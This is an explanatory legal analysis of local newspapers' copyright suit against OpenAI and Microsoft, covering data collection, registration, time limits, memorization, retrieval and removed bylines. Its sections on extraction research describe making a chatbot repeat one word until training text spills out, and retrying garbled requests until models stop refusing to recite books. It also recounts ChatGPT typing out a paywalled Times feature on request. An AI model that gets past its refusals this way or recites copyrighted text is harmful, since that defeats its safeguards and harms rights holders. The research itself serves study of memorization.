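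OpenAI may be able to run such a search itself. The New York Times (2026), a plaintiff in the older cases, reported in July that the news companies had accused OpenAI of misleading the court for two years about its ability to search its training data for their articles. The companies want the court to penalise OpenAI. If the accusation is true, OpenAI could presumably also search the data for Long Island Herald articles.

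### Could crawlers have copied paywalled articles?

The publishers give no example of a paywalled article that OpenAI copied. Whether a crawler could have copied one depends on the kind of paywall. Some newspapers' servers send the full article only to logged-in readers, so a crawler without a password gets the headline and perhaps a few lines. Others send the full article to everyone, along with a script that hides the text from non-subscribers. PPC Land describes reporting from November 2025 that Common Crawl's software never runs that script, so it can archive the whole article. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* also cites a 2025 report in The Atlantic that Common Crawl ignores paywalls and blocks.

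OpenAI says in its GPT-6 Astra summary that its own crawler "is not designed to circumvent captchas or paywalls" or to reach password-protected pages. That could be true even if its training data contains many subscriber-only articles, because Common Crawl could have collected them first. The publishers would then be wrong to say that OpenAI crawled those pages, but they could still object that it copied them from the archive. To prove this, they would need to find the text in OpenAI's data and show what type of paywall each paper had at the time.

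The newspapers have not made a separate legal claim about the paywalls. Another part of the DMCA, section 1201, prohibits bypassing technical barriers that control access to copyrighted works, but none of the three counts relies on it.

### What newspapers can and cannot block

A newspaper can also ask crawlers to stay away through robots.txt, a text file on its website that lists which crawlers may visit which pages, but the file cannot block them. Judge Sidney Stein, who oversees the consolidated OpenAI litigation, held that robots.txt does not control access to a website and therefore dismissed a section 1201 claim by Ziff Davis, the owner of Mashable. He later refused to let the company add such a claim again, ChatGPT Is Eating the World reported.

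OpenAI says that its training crawler, GPTBot, obeys robots.txt, and that it takes steps to apply instructions addressed to GPTBot when it uses public datasets. This could keep a newspaper's pages out of future models even if Common Crawl had archived them. But these assurances came too late for the text that the consultant found. In March 2023, OpenAI announced its first web agent that publishers could block by name, but that agent browsed on behalf of users, and GPTBot came later. By its own account, OpenAI had been crawling the web for GPT-5.2's training data since about 2018.

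In those years, a newspaper could have blocked Common Crawl's crawler by name, if its staff had known about it and seen a reason to. It could also have blocked every crawler, including Google's, but it might then have disappeared from search results. Blocking crawlers now will not remove an article from a dataset that OpenAI has already stored, or undo the training of an existing model. It also will not protect copies on other websites, such as those of a news aggregator or a partner paper.

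Newspapers can block a crawler more firmly by refusing all requests from its IP addresses, which OpenAI now publishes for its bots. The Richner publishers point out that the makers of Newspaper, the extraction program, advertised a feature for "avoiding IP blocks". The publishers offer no evidence that OpenAI used it for that purpose.

By the end of 2023, 48% of the most widely used news websites in ten countries were blocking OpenAI's crawlers, according to Reuters Institute research that OpenAI cites in its September brief. The Richner publishers do not say whether or when their papers blocked them. They rely instead on their paywalls, copyright notices and links to terms of use. OpenAI is likely to ask whether and when the papers blocked its crawlers, because it argues in the older cases that news sites gave implied permission for browsing until they blocked it. It has not extended that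 argument to training.

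## The infringement claim and why only five publishers bring it

To win an infringement claim, a newspaper must prove that it owns a valid copyright and that the defendant copied protected expression from the work. The Supreme Court stated this test in a 1991 case about telephone directories. Thirty of the 35 publishers cannot bring the claim because they have not listed any registered works. The other five can, but their best evidence concerns copying from more than three years before they sued, so OpenAI may argue that they are too late.

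### What a newspaper owns

A newspaper company owns the copyright in what its employees write for it. A freelancer keeps the copyright unless a written contract provides otherwise. This matters to a paper like The New York Amsterdam News, which has more freelancers than employees. Richner Communications (2026) and the other publishers also mention that local papers publish obituaries, job listings and apartment notices. Families and advertisers write many of these, and printing them does not give a paper the copyright.

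Some of what a paper does own has little copyright protection. According to PPC Land, OpenAI cited a set of sports results from 1941, a television schedule for the 1976 Winter Olympics and a list of Colorado snow totals in the older cases as works with only thin copyright. Local papers publish a lot of similar material.

### Where the copying is said to have happened

The publishers allege copying at several stages, and building the datasets is the easiest to understand. When OpenAI saved a newspaper's page to its servers, or downloaded an archive that contained the page, it made a copy. That would be true even if it had never trained a model on the text.

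Training involves further copies. In *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), Judge Stein of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York ruled on complaints by the Times, Alden's dailies and the Center for Investigative Reporting, the nonprofit behind Mother Jones. He summarised their allegation that training includes storing copies of the articles in computer memory. OpenAI could argue that text passing briefly through memory is not a copy, since the federal appeals court in New York ruled in 2008 that data held for about a second did not count. That argument would not help with a dataset that sat on Microsoft's supercomputers throughout a training run.

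Axios' *NYT case against OpenAI and Microsoft can advance* (2025) pointed out that neither company tried to get the core of the training claim in the Times's case dismissed at the outset. OpenAI did try to get the oldest part dismissed as filed too late. OpenAI's main defense is fair use, which does not deny that copying took place.

The claim that a stored model is itself a copy of the articles it has memorized is more speculative, and the publishers plead it on information and belief. The claim doesn't fail just because nobody can read the parameters as articles, since the statute covers copies that people can perceive only with the help of a machine. But the theory covers only articles the model has memorized. If no prompt can reproduce an article, it is hard to see what a court would identify as the copy.

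Chatbot answers raise a different difficulty because they often reword their sources. Judge Stein permanently dismissed the Center for Investigative Reporting's claim over ChatGPT's "abridgments" of its articles, finding that they were not similar enough to the articles' protected expression. Another judge in the same court was more receptive to news publishers suing the AI company Cohere. Some of Cohere's summaries copied several whole paragraphs, and the judge declined to set a minimum amount of copying, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Advanced Local Media LLC v. Cohere Inc* (2025). Sookman, in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI*, reports that Judge Stein also accepted in December 2025 that claims over AI output can survive an early challenge. A reply that gives the result of a school board vote in new words is therefore probably safe, while one that repeats the reporter's paragraphs is not. The Richner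 publishers have yet to present a chatbot answer that repeats one of their articles.

The Richner publishers also left out a fallback claim that the Times and Alden's papers included, that OpenAI and Microsoft contributed to infringement by users. Those plaintiffs could rely on it if a court decided that the user, not the company, makes the copy that appears in a chat. Judge Stein let that claim proceed. The Richner publishers' second count concerns control over infringement by the OpenAI companies and does not mention users, so they might have to ask the court for permission to add a claim about users' infringement.

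### What registration changes

The rule that the owner of a US work must register it before suing comes from section 411(a) of the Copyright Act. In 2019 the Supreme Court ruled, in a case brought by a news organisation, that sending in an application is not enough. The owner has to wait until the Copyright Office has acted on it. (An owner whose application the Office refuses may still sue.)

Under Section 412, copyright owners who register a work after the infringement began can still sue, but they cannot recover statutory damages or their lawyers' fees. They can recover both if they registered within three months of first publication.

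Suppose a paper published its story about the library in spring 2017 and OpenAI first copied it in 2019. If the paper registered the story before OpenAI copied it, it could ask for statutory damages. If it registered in 2021, it would have to prove how much money it lost from the copying, or how much of OpenAI's profits came from that story. For one local article, either sum is likely to be tiny and expensive to prove.

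The five registered publishers are:

- Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, Inc., which publishes the statewide paper of that name in Little Rock
- Concord Publishing House, a Missouri company whose papers include the Southeast Missourian
- H.S. Gere & Sons, which publishes the Daily Hampshire Gazette in Massachusetts
- The New Mexican, which publishes the Santa Fe New Mexican
- Newspapers of New Hampshire, which publishes the Concord Monitor and the Valley News.

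Concord Publishing House is unrelated to the Concord Monitor, despite its name. H.S. Gere and Newspapers of New Hampshire share a parent, Newspapers of New England. The five companies together employ about 650 people, roughly a sixth of the coalition's staff, so they are mostly mid-sized local publishers.

The publishers say that a sixth company, Eagle Urban Media, which owns the Brooklyn Daily Eagle, also has registered works, but it does not join the infringement counts and they do not explain why. Perhaps its registrations cover the wrong articles or came too late to be worth much.

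The registered publishers also have to connect their registrations to what the crawlers collected. A registration for a printed issue covers the articles in it, but the crawlers copied web pages. The publishers say the five routinely put their print articles online in substantially the same form, including articles from older editions. If so, the difference should not matter much, though it could for a story that a paper published only online or rewrote heavily between the website and the next morning's edition.

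### Why most local papers did not register

Registering a single work is cheap, but registration is a nuisance for newspapers because they constantly produce new work. The Copyright Office lets a paper register a month of issues with one application, which costs $95 under the office's 2020 fee schedule, or $1,140 a year for each title. The paper has to apply within about three months and supply complete copies of the issues.

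A family weekly could afford $1,140 a year if it saw a reason to register, but a chain like CherryRoad would pay about $116,000 a year to register all of its 102 or so outlets this way. Someone also has to do the paperwork every month, at papers where three people may produce the whole edition.

Until 2018, the Copyright Office designed its group option for daily papers and expected microfilm copies. News websites had no group option until July 2024, so a publisher with online-only stories had to file many separate applications. Now a publisher can register a month of updates to a news site for $95, submitting images of the home page instead of a copy of every article. This helps with new reporting, but it came five years too late for the text that the publishers' consultant found in C4 and OpenWebText.

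For most of those years, paying for registration also had little obvious benefit. A week-old council report has little resale value, and the websites that copied such reports were usually too poor to be worth suing. Registration is worth the money when a rich defendant copies an enormous number of articles, which few local publishers were planning for in 2017.

### Whether the other thirty could register now

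The owner of a staff-written article can register it at any time during its copyright, which lasts 95 years from publication. But the monthly discount covers only recent issues. For older ones, a paper would generally need an ordinary application at $65 an issue, so registering ten years of a weekly would cost about $34,000. For the Mountain Home News, that is nearly half of the roughly $70,000 a year that subscriptions might bring in. Faster handling costs another $800 per application.

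A publisher could limit the cost by registering only issues with articles that appear in OpenAI's data. But it needs access to the data to identify those issues, and it may get that access only if the CMI count survives. The publishers have reserved the right to add registered works later, which leaves room for this approach.

Newly registered publishers would have to amend the complaint or start a second case. Amending is somewhat risky because judges have disagreed about how far a plaintiff can use an amendment to get around the rule that registration must come before a lawsuit. Filing separately and asking the court to handle the cases together may be safer.

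They would gain infringement claims, including against Microsoft, that could survive if the CMI count failed. They could also ask the court to order the removal of their works from datasets and models, which the current complaint requests only for registered works. For old articles, they would probably not gain statutory damages or lawyers' fees. Courts generally treat a defendant's repeated copying of the same work as one continuing infringement under section 412, so training GPT-6 on a story that OpenAI had already used for GPT-3 would not make its owner eligible for either. A law firm working for a share of the winnings might not find such claims worth the effort.

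Section 412 is no obstacle if a paper registers this month's issues on time and ChatGPT then copies one of the stories. A small publisher worried about retrieval, which depends on fresh reporting, would probably gain more by registering its future issues than its archive.

### The three-year limit

The three-year limit comes from section 507(b) of the Copyright Act, and each new act of infringement starts its own three-year period. A suit filed on 24 June 2026 can therefore cover infringement from 24 June 2023 onward. For anything earlier, the publishers need the discovery rule, which starts the three years when the owner learned, or should have learned, of the infringement.

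| Model | Release | Position relative to 24 June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | more than three years before |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | three years before |
| GPT-3.5, behind the first ChatGPT | November 2022 | seven months before |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | three months before |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | after |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | after |
| GPT-5.5 | by June 2026 | after |

OpenAI had to gather the text and train each model before releasing it, so the copying for everything up to GPT-4 falls outside the automatic three years. The five registered publishers took their token counts from imitations of the GPT-2 and GPT-3 data, so their evidence is for copying that may be too old. They rely mostly on inference to show the copying that is clearly recent enough.

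Dividing the claim into separate acts helps the publishers here. OpenAI might have downloaded a story in 2018 and used the stored text again to train a model in 2025. Even if a court ruled that the publisher was too late to sue over the download, the copies made during the later training run would have their own time limit. OpenAI also kept offering GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 after June 2023, so some of their answers fall within the three years. Most retrieval does too, because ChatGPT users first got it through Browse with Bing in May 2023.

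OpenAI has already argued that other newspapers, the Times and Alden's dailies, were too late to sue over the GPT-2 and GPT-3 datasets. Judge Stein of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York rejected the argument in April 2025. Because the time limit is a defence, OpenAI had to show that the Times should have discovered the copying by 27 December 2020, three years before it sued, and that Alden's papers should have discovered it by 30 April 2021.

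OpenAI's evidence included a May 2020 Microsoft article about a supercomputer for training AI and a Times story from that November, in which reporter Cade Metz wrote that OpenAI's system learned by analysing nearly a trillion words from blogs, social media and the rest of the internet. Judge Stein did not think this was enough to alert the Times that OpenAI had copied its articles specifically. Copyright owners have no general duty to police the internet, and being able to search for infringement does not by itself mean they should have found it. The judge also refused to hold the Times to a higher standard as a sophisticated publisher.

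Joshua Weigensberg, a copyright lawyer quoted by Mehta (2025) in *Why OpenAI Opinion Provides 'Roadmap' for Practitioners*, concluded from the ruling that owners who only now discover years-old training on their works are not necessarily too late to sue. But *A Review of the NYT v. Microsoft AI-Copyright Ruling*, on Eric Goldman's blog, noted that the judge left open the possibility that evidence gathered later would show undue delay. OpenAI does not seem to have found much such evidence so far. Its September brief in the older news cases, *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), relies on fair use, implied permission and the weakness of the CMI claims. The brief does not argue the time limit, though OpenAI could still do so at a trial.

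### Why a later filing date may matter

The Richner publishers filed two and a half years after the Times, so OpenAI can use the publicity from those years against them. To defeat their older claims, it has to show that they should have discovered the copying by 24 June 2023. In explaining why the Times had no reason to know in 2020, Judge Stein pointed out that OpenAI became "a household name" only when it released ChatGPT in November 2022. That date works against the Richner publishers because it is seven months before their cutoff. Loeb & Loeb's *New York Times v. Microsoft Corp* (2025) also noted how little anyone had written about OpenAI's products in 2019 and 2020, but by June 2023 they were in the news every day.

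OpenAI could point to something more specific, an online tool that The Washington Post published in April 2023. Anyone could enter a website's address and see how many tokens in C4 came from that site. The publishers' consultant later searched the same dataset, and for a single site the Post's tool gave a similar kind of answer for free.

The publishers have decent replies. C4 was Google's dataset, and the Post could not say what was in OpenAI's. OpenAI had refused in March 2023 to disclose how it built the data for GPT-4. The first authors to sue over ChatGPT's training did so on 28 June 2023, four days after the relevant date, and it would be harsh to expect a newspaper in Santa Fe or Northampton to have discovered the use of its work before they did. A newspaper also could not tell from ChatGPT's fame that its own articles were in the data, and OpenAI lost on this point against the Times.

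The publishers' older claims would probably survive an early motion to dismiss, because a judge at that stage can reject them as too late only if the complaint itself shows that they are. The publishers say only that they learned of the copying "years later" and give no date. If the claims survive, OpenAI would be entitled to ask each publisher for the date and to search its emails for any in which an editor mentioned the Post's tool or complained about ChatGPT in the spring of 2023. One such email could defeat that publisher's claims over GPT-3, but it would not decide the other four publishers' claims.

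The discovery rule itself is also in some doubt. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that an owner with a timely claim can recover money no matter how long ago the infringement occurred, but it assumed without deciding that the discovery rule is valid. If the justices rejected the rule, the five publishers would lose their claims over the building of the early datasets, even if they had good reason not to know about the infringement sooner.

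The limit also applies to the CMI count and affects any plan to register now. If some of the thirty added infringement claims in June 2027, OpenAI would argue that those claims automatically cover copying only since June 2024. They would then need the discovery rule to cover another year of copying, unless the court treated the new claims as part of the original complaint.

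## The claim that ChatGPT and Copilot reproduce news articles

A chatbot can output the text of a news article that its model memorized in training, or it can fetch the newspaper's web page when a user asks a question and take text from that. The publishers allege that both have happened to their work, but their 55-page complaint contains no example of ChatGPT or Copilot reproducing a passage from any of their papers.

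Richner Communications and the other publishers rely on tests by news organisations that sued earlier, including The New York Times, Alden's dailies and Ziff Davis. In some of these tests, ChatGPT produced hundreds of words from a single article. The publishers reason that their own articles were in the same training data, so the same models would have reproduced those too. They believe OpenAI has since taken those models offline, which would prevent them from running the same tests on their own articles now.

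That is a reasonable explanation for the lack of memorized examples, but a weaker one for the lack of retrieved examples. ChatGPT still fetches news pages, so an editor at one of the newspapers could ask it about that day's front page and save the answer. A screenshot would have helped to support the publishers' claim that such answers repeat newspaper text "oftentimes verbatim or in close paraphrase". They say only that OpenAI also withdrew the versions that did this to other publishers.

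### How a model recites an article

To recite an article, a model has to pick the original token at every step, so its chance of reciting a passage is the product of the chances for each token. If each original token has a 90% chance of being picked, the model will recite 50 tokens, or about 40 words, roughly once in 200 attempts. At 99%, it will recite those 50 tokens about 60% of the time, but a whole 600-token story only once in 400 attempts. Testers can improve the odds by setting the model to always choose its most likely token and by prompting it with the article's first paragraphs.

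A language model rarely gives any single next word a probability near 100%. After "the school board voted to", for example, a news story could continue in hundreds of ways. If a model gives probabilities that high to the exact words of a story for several paragraphs, it has almost certainly trained on that text, usually more than once.

### The Times's examples and OpenAI's reply

When the Times sued in December 2023, it attached 100 examples of GPT-4 repeating its articles. One came from a Pulitzer-winning 2019 investigation of reckless lending to New York taxi drivers. Testers gave GPT-4 the opening of an article, and it continued in words nearly identical to the published text. In another example, a user told ChatGPT that a paywall was keeping them from "Snow Fall", a 2012 feature about a deadly avalanche, and asked it to type out the first paragraph. ChatGPT did so, and supplied more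 when the user asked for the next one.

Alden's papers make a similar accusation. Daily News' *First Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that the products pass on the papers' content to users, sometimes verbatim from paywalled websites.

OpenAI replies that the Times "went to elaborate lengths" to manipulate its prompts and force the results. In a February 2024 motion, the company said that the Times had needed tens of thousands of attempts and had fed the model parts of the articles it was trying to reproduce. The number of failures matters because 100 successes in 200 attempts would suggest a far more common problem than 100 in 50,000. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026) reported in March that OpenAI, still trying to learn that number, had asked the court for the prompts and outputs behind the exhibit and for permission to question the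 consultant who worked on it.

OpenAI's reply is persuasive about how rarely an ordinary user would see such output, but much less persuasive about whether GPT-4 had memorized the articles. A model can infer what a story is about from its opening paragraph, but nobody could guess the next several paragraphs word for word from that. The Times's examples are therefore better evidence that a model contains copies of some articles than that ChatGPT has been giving those articles to readers.

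### What researchers have extracted from commercial models

The Richner publishers cite one academic paper when they introduce memorization. It is a poor choice because its experiments were on image-generating models. Research on commercial chatbots would have been better.

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (2025), first circulated in 2023, Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word, such as "poem", forever. After many repetitions, the model sometimes began producing other text. The researchers compared that text with a huge collection of web pages and counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens. They recovered more than 10,000 different passages of training text for about $200 in fees. The results show that the model had memorized a lot, but the method is of little use for finding a particular article because the researchers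 could not choose which passages came out.

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to extract particular books. They gave each model the beginning of a book and asked it to continue. If it refused, they tried many slightly garbled versions of the request until one worked. Once the model started, they kept asking it to go on, then measured how much of the book appeared in long, nearly exact blocks. For the first Harry Potter novel, the highest shares reproduced were 95.8% by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% by xAI's Grok 3. Gemini and Grok complied without garbled requests.

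OpenAI's GPT-4.1 produced only 4% of the book, took many more attempts to get started, and eventually refused to continue. The refusal doesn't show that the model hasn't memorized the rest, since OpenAI trains its models to turn down such requests. Still, the result helps newspapers suing OpenAI less than one might expect from the headline figure of 95.8%, and Harry Potter is very different from a news report about a school board.

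Tests on news articles come mainly from the consolidated OpenAI litigation, where both sides hired experts. OpenAI reports these results:

| Who ran the test | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert | Prompts about 710 randomly chosen works | No recitation in more than 68,000 outputs |
| OpenAI's expert | More than 9,400 prompts designed to force recitation of 19 works | On average, 2.3% of each work |
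| Experts for the Times, Alden's papers and Ziff Davis | More than 250 million prompts, including to models the public cannot use | Partial recitation of under 2.6% of works; on average, under 4.4% of each of those |

OpenAI presents the last row as proof that its models reproduce very little, and 4.4% of a 1,000-word article is only about 44 words. But the Times's claims alone cover six million articles. If the true share of articles with any text reproduced is close to 2.6%, the experts got at least a fragment of more than 150,000 articles. These figures don't show how many of those fragments are long enough to infringe, and a low average could still include a few articles reproduced nearly whole.

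### Why repetition matters

Each time a model trains on a passage, it becomes a little more likely to produce that wording, so repetition has a large effect. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) found that models produced a sequence appearing ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one appearing once.

A celebrated national story has many chances to be repeated because other sites republish it, bloggers quote it at length and Reddit users link to it. OpenAI said in its 2024 motion that nearly all the passages in The New York Times's exhibit were already on several public websites. In its *Third Amended Complaint* (2026), the Times alleges that OpenAI and Microsoft also gave its content "particular emphasis" when they built their models.

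A story about a library closing in a small town probably appeared on one website. GPT-3 would have trained on it about three times if it was in WebText2, and usually not at all if it was only in Common Crawl. This lack of repetition seriously weakens the Richner publishers' assumption that models which reproduced Times articles would also have reproduced articles from the Mountain Home News.

A model is most likely to have memorized stories that hundreds of local papers ran, such as agency reports and syndicated columns, which a local paper usually doesn't own. Of the paper's own work, the stories most likely to be memorized would be an investigation that national outlets quoted at length, or a story that a chain such as Ogden posted on dozens of its sites. OpenAI's removal of near-duplicates would have reduced this repetition too, though such filters miss copies that differ enough.

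However, larger models generally memorize more of their training data, including text that appears in it only a few times. GPT-4 and its successors could therefore have memorized local stories that GPT-3 did not, but the publishers need a test to show that they did.

### How retrieval works

A chatbot that retrieves articles can copy a story published once, an hour ago, as easily as a famous one, because it doesn't need to have memorized the text. Retrieval is therefore a more plausible way than memorization for a local article to end up in a chatbot's answer.

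OpenAI and PPC Land describe the steps in Browse, OpenAI's name in court for ChatGPT's web-browsing service. Suppose a resident asks whether the town library is closing:

1. ChatGPT turns the question into a search query and adds useful details, such as the town and the date.
2. It sends the query to Microsoft's search engine, Bing, which returns links and short snippets.
3. ChatGPT decides which links look relevant and requests those pages.
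4. Browse selects an excerpt from each page.
5. The model writes an answer based on the excerpts, with links to the sources.

OpenAI says the user never sees the excerpts, and that the model limits how many words of an answer can come from any one source. It also says that more than 96% of the copies in Browse that news organisations complain about were only Bing's snippets, because ChatGPT never requested the page.

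OpenAI describes Browse as combining facts from many pages, for example when ChatGPT reads fifty reports to answer a question about a hurricane. But a local library vote may have been covered by only one journalist, which leaves ChatGPT no other reports to combine. The limit on words from a single source then becomes the main protection against copying, and OpenAI does not state that limit in its public brief.

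Retrieval can also infringe copyright before the model writes anything, because fetching a page copies it. OpenAI argues that this copying is fair use, regardless of what the answer contains.

### When a summary infringes

A summary infringes if it takes enough of the reporter's expression, which includes how the reporter selected and arranged the material as well as the exact words. A summary that people read instead of the article does not infringe for that reason alone.

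The federal appeals court in New York applied this rule to news in 1999, when the Japanese business newspaper publisher Nikkei sued Comline, which sold English "abstracts" of Nikkei's articles. The court found that most of the abstracts infringed because they followed the articles almost sentence by sentence, with small changes of phrasing. It cleared a couple that organised the same facts differently. OpenAI correctly cites the case for the principle that anyone may restate facts, although Nikkei won most of the case.

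An answer saying that the board voted 5–2 to close the library in June to save $300,000 repeats only facts, which copyright does not protect. But an answer could infringe, even if it shares no complete sentence with the article, if it opens with the reporter's description of a child returning her last book and then follows the reporter's sequence of quotations and background in slightly altered words. A newspaper does not gain copyright in a mayor's words by quoting them.

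A short item about a road closure is almost all facts, so it is easy to summarise lawfully. The long features and investigations that cost a paper the most to produce also contain the most expression that copyright can protect.

### What Judge Stein has ruled on outputs

Judge Stein has been much more skeptical of claims about news summaries than of claims about copied text. In April 2025, he dismissed the claim over ChatGPT's "abridgments" because works that share only facts and ideas are not similar in the legal sense.

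Six months later, he let a group of authors proceed with a claim that ChatGPT's outputs infringed their books. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Can't Nix Claims ChatGPT Outputs Infringe Copyrights* (2025), he relied on a summary and an outline for a sequel, both about the work of George R.R. Martin, who wrote the *Game of Thrones* novels. The rulings are consistent because a detailed plot summary can take protected expression when a novelist invented the events, but a reporter doesn't invent events such as a school board's vote. The October ruling is therefore less useful to newspapers than its result suggests.

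The decision most relevant to the Richner publishers came in December 2025, in Ziff Davis's case. OpenAI sought dismissal of a claim that it had distributed articles without their copyright information, arguing that the only people known to have received copies from ChatGPT were Ziff Davis's own lawyers and experts. Stein (2025), in *Opinion & Order*, rejected that argument because Ziff Davis had shown that ChatGPT could produce such copies, which made it plausible that other people had received them too. He also accepted that giving a user a copy could count as distribution, partly because OpenAI's terms of use purport to transfer ownership of the output to the user.

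The Richner publishers are asking the court to infer more than Ziff Davis did. Ziff Davis had copies of its own articles and argued that strangers might have received such copies too. The Richner publishers rely on copies of other companies' articles to argue that theirs were also reproduced. Their claim may still survive, because a judge has to draw reasonable inferences in a plaintiff's favour at this stage. But when Judge Stein also let Ziff Davis sue over infringement by ChatGPT's users, he pointed to the "numerous examples" of infringing outputs in its complaint, and the Richner complaint has none.

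These rulings decided only whether the claims could go forward. A victory for OpenAI on training would not necessarily end the dispute over outputs. OpenAI accepts in a footnote to its September brief that an answer too similar to an article would need its own infringement analysis.

### What the chat logs show

After a long fight over users' privacy, OpenAI gave the news organisations a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI's expert searched them for the articles in the older cases and found 24 verbatim recitations, about one in every 830,000 conversations. The longest passages the experts identified were 29 and 43 words long. OpenAI relied on the figure of 24 again in October, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026).

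According to OpenAI, the news organisations' experts found similarly low rates, ranging from 0.000002% of conversations for The Intercept to 0.00011% for the Times and Alden's papers combined. Few users seem to ask about these articles at all. OpenAI (2025) cited the news organisations' own earlier estimate that between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations had any particular bearing on their claims, or 200 to 1,200 conversations in a sample of 20 million.

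Even a low rate can produce a fair number of copies at ChatGPT's scale. At 24 per 20 million, every billion conversations would include about 1,200 recitations of these plaintiffs' articles. The count also covers only verbatim text, so it would exclude close paraphrases of the kind for which Comline was found liable.

The news organisations say the sample is unreliable. In a July motion for sanctions, they accuse OpenAI of deleting or compressing billions of conversations, replacing millions of the logs they had asked for, and blacking out so much that the rest became unusable (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample. If conversations with copied news were more likely than others to be removed or blacked out, the true rate would be higher than the rate in the sample, and a larger sample selected in the same way would not fix that.

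One possible bias was that OpenAI had added a filter to block recitation, so later conversations would contain less of it. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that in March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million more logs from before the filter. PPC Land gives a total of 68 alleged recitations in 108 million conversations, presumably the two sets combined. That is about one in 1.6 million, or half the rate in the first sample. Recitation therefore does not seem to have been much more common before the filter, unless it was concentrated in the missing conversations.

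Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Microsoft says Copilot chat logs undercut New York Times copyright claims*, reported that by Microsoft's count, 59,545 of 8.2 million Copilot conversations shared at least 16 words with the plaintiffs' news content. That is one in 138, around 6,000 times the ChatGPT rate. Part of the gap may come from retrieval, because Copilot grew out of Bing's chatbot and draws on search results, and part may come from what each company counted. Sixteen matching words could be a quotation from a politician or text that the user pasted in, and Microsoft says that only 24 responses qualified by a stricter measure. Even so, the Copilot logs look like a better place to search for copied news than the ChatGPT logs.

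Nobody has reported searching either set for the Richner publishers' articles. The Times and Alden's papers have more than six million works, and at their experts' rate, 20 million conversations would contain about 22 recitations of them. If the publishers have about 300,000 articles and ChatGPT recited them at the same rate per article, the same sample would contain roughly one. The estimate is crude because many of the Times's articles are too old to have been online, which would raise the figure for local papers, and local stories are less widely copied, which would lower it. Still, it suggests that the publishers would need to search far more than 20 million conversations to find many recitations of their articles, or would do better to look at retrieval.

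## The claim that OpenAI removed bylines and copyright notices

Thirty of the 35 publishers bring only the copyright management information (CMI) claim. It doesn't require them to have registered the copyright in their articles or to show that ChatGPT repeated one.

Other news sites had brought the same claim because they had not registered their articles. Nieman Lab pointed out in November 2024 that the Copyright Office's group registration option for news websites, introduced that year, came too late for most digital publishers that wanted to sue OpenAI. Raw Story and AlterNet, two progressive news sites, had sued over CMI alone early that year, as did The Intercept, an investigative site. They used the same law firm and nearly identical complaints, but two judges in the same court reached opposite results.

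### What section 1202 requires

Under section 1202(b)(1) of the DMCA, a publisher has to prove that:

- its article carried CMI
- OpenAI intentionally removed or altered that information without permission
- OpenAI knew, or had reasonable grounds to know, that the removal would "induce, enable, facilitate, or conceal" copyright infringement.

Deliberately removing a byline is therefore not enough. A magazine that cuts the author's name from a properly licensed article to save space has removed CMI on purpose, but the removal doesn't help or hide any infringement.

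The publishers should have little trouble showing that their articles carried CMI. Richner Communications cites a Long Island Herald article, "Valley Stream North seniors learn life lessons", which has a title and a byline, on a page with a copyright notice and terms of use. The law counts all of these as CMI, along with links to them. OpenAI could still argue that a general notice at the foot of a web page doesn't belong to any particular article, and courts have disagreed on this. In the older news cases, OpenAI assumes for the sake of argument that some articles carried CMI, and disputes the rest of the claim.

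### What Dragnet and Newspaper do to a web page

OpenAI used both programs to extract the articles in WebText, but they work differently. Dragnet splits a page into blocks and estimates whether each block is part of the main content, based on signs such as how much of the block is links. Its creators wrote in 2013 that they wanted to separate the content from menus, advertising and "copyright notices and the like". On the Long Island Herald page, Dragnet should keep the paragraphs about the seniors and discard the menu, the advertisements and the copyright notice. The publishers believe it would usually discard the title and byline too, because these are outside the body of the article.

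Newspaper sorts a page into separate fields, including the title, the authors and the article text. According to the publishers, a developer can choose to keep the title and authors, but not copyright notices or terms of use. So OpenAI could have kept the byline of any page it processed with Newspaper. The publishers believe OpenAI took only the article text so the results would match Dragnet's, but they have not seen OpenAI's code.

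There is good evidence that CMI was missing from WebText. OpenAI published a sample of it on GitHub, and Ziff Davis alleged that the sample contained the full body text of hundreds of its articles. Stein (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, noted that the complete copies Ziff Davis filed as examples contained neither CMI nor links to it.

The Richner publishers mention such finds by others but offer none of their own from the sample, which is surprising because anyone can download it. The sample holds about 250,000 of WebText's 8 million documents, or roughly 3%. If articles averaged about 600 tokens, the consultant's count for OpenWebText implies that WebText had more than 5,000 of the publishers' articles, so the sample should contain well over 100. Even one article missing its headline and byline would be better evidence of removal than anything in the complaint.

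### Whether OpenAI did the same for later models

WebText cannot support the claim for every publisher. The consultant found no text in OpenWebText from 14 of the 35 publishers, including Richner Communications, whose article illustrates the claim, and Ogden. Thirteen of those 14 have no other claim. They need to show that OpenAI also removed CMI from other data, mainly Common Crawl.

The publishers allege, on information and belief, that OpenAI has used the same or similar extraction methods for every model since GPT-2. Their reason is that OpenAI has never announced a change. But OpenAI has disclosed very little about its datasets since GPT-3, as the publishers themselves complain, so the lack of an announcement is very weak evidence that its methods stayed the same.

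OpenAI's September brief in the older news cases is better evidence for the publishers. In it, OpenAI explains that a web page arrives as thousands of lines of code, and that it ran scripts to find and keep the useful block of human language. It acknowledges that the scripts may have left some alleged CMI behind as "not useful for model training". The public version doesn't name the scripts or the models they were used for. Still, OpenAI is describing how it prepares web data in general, which supports the publishers' theory even if it was no longer using Dragnet.

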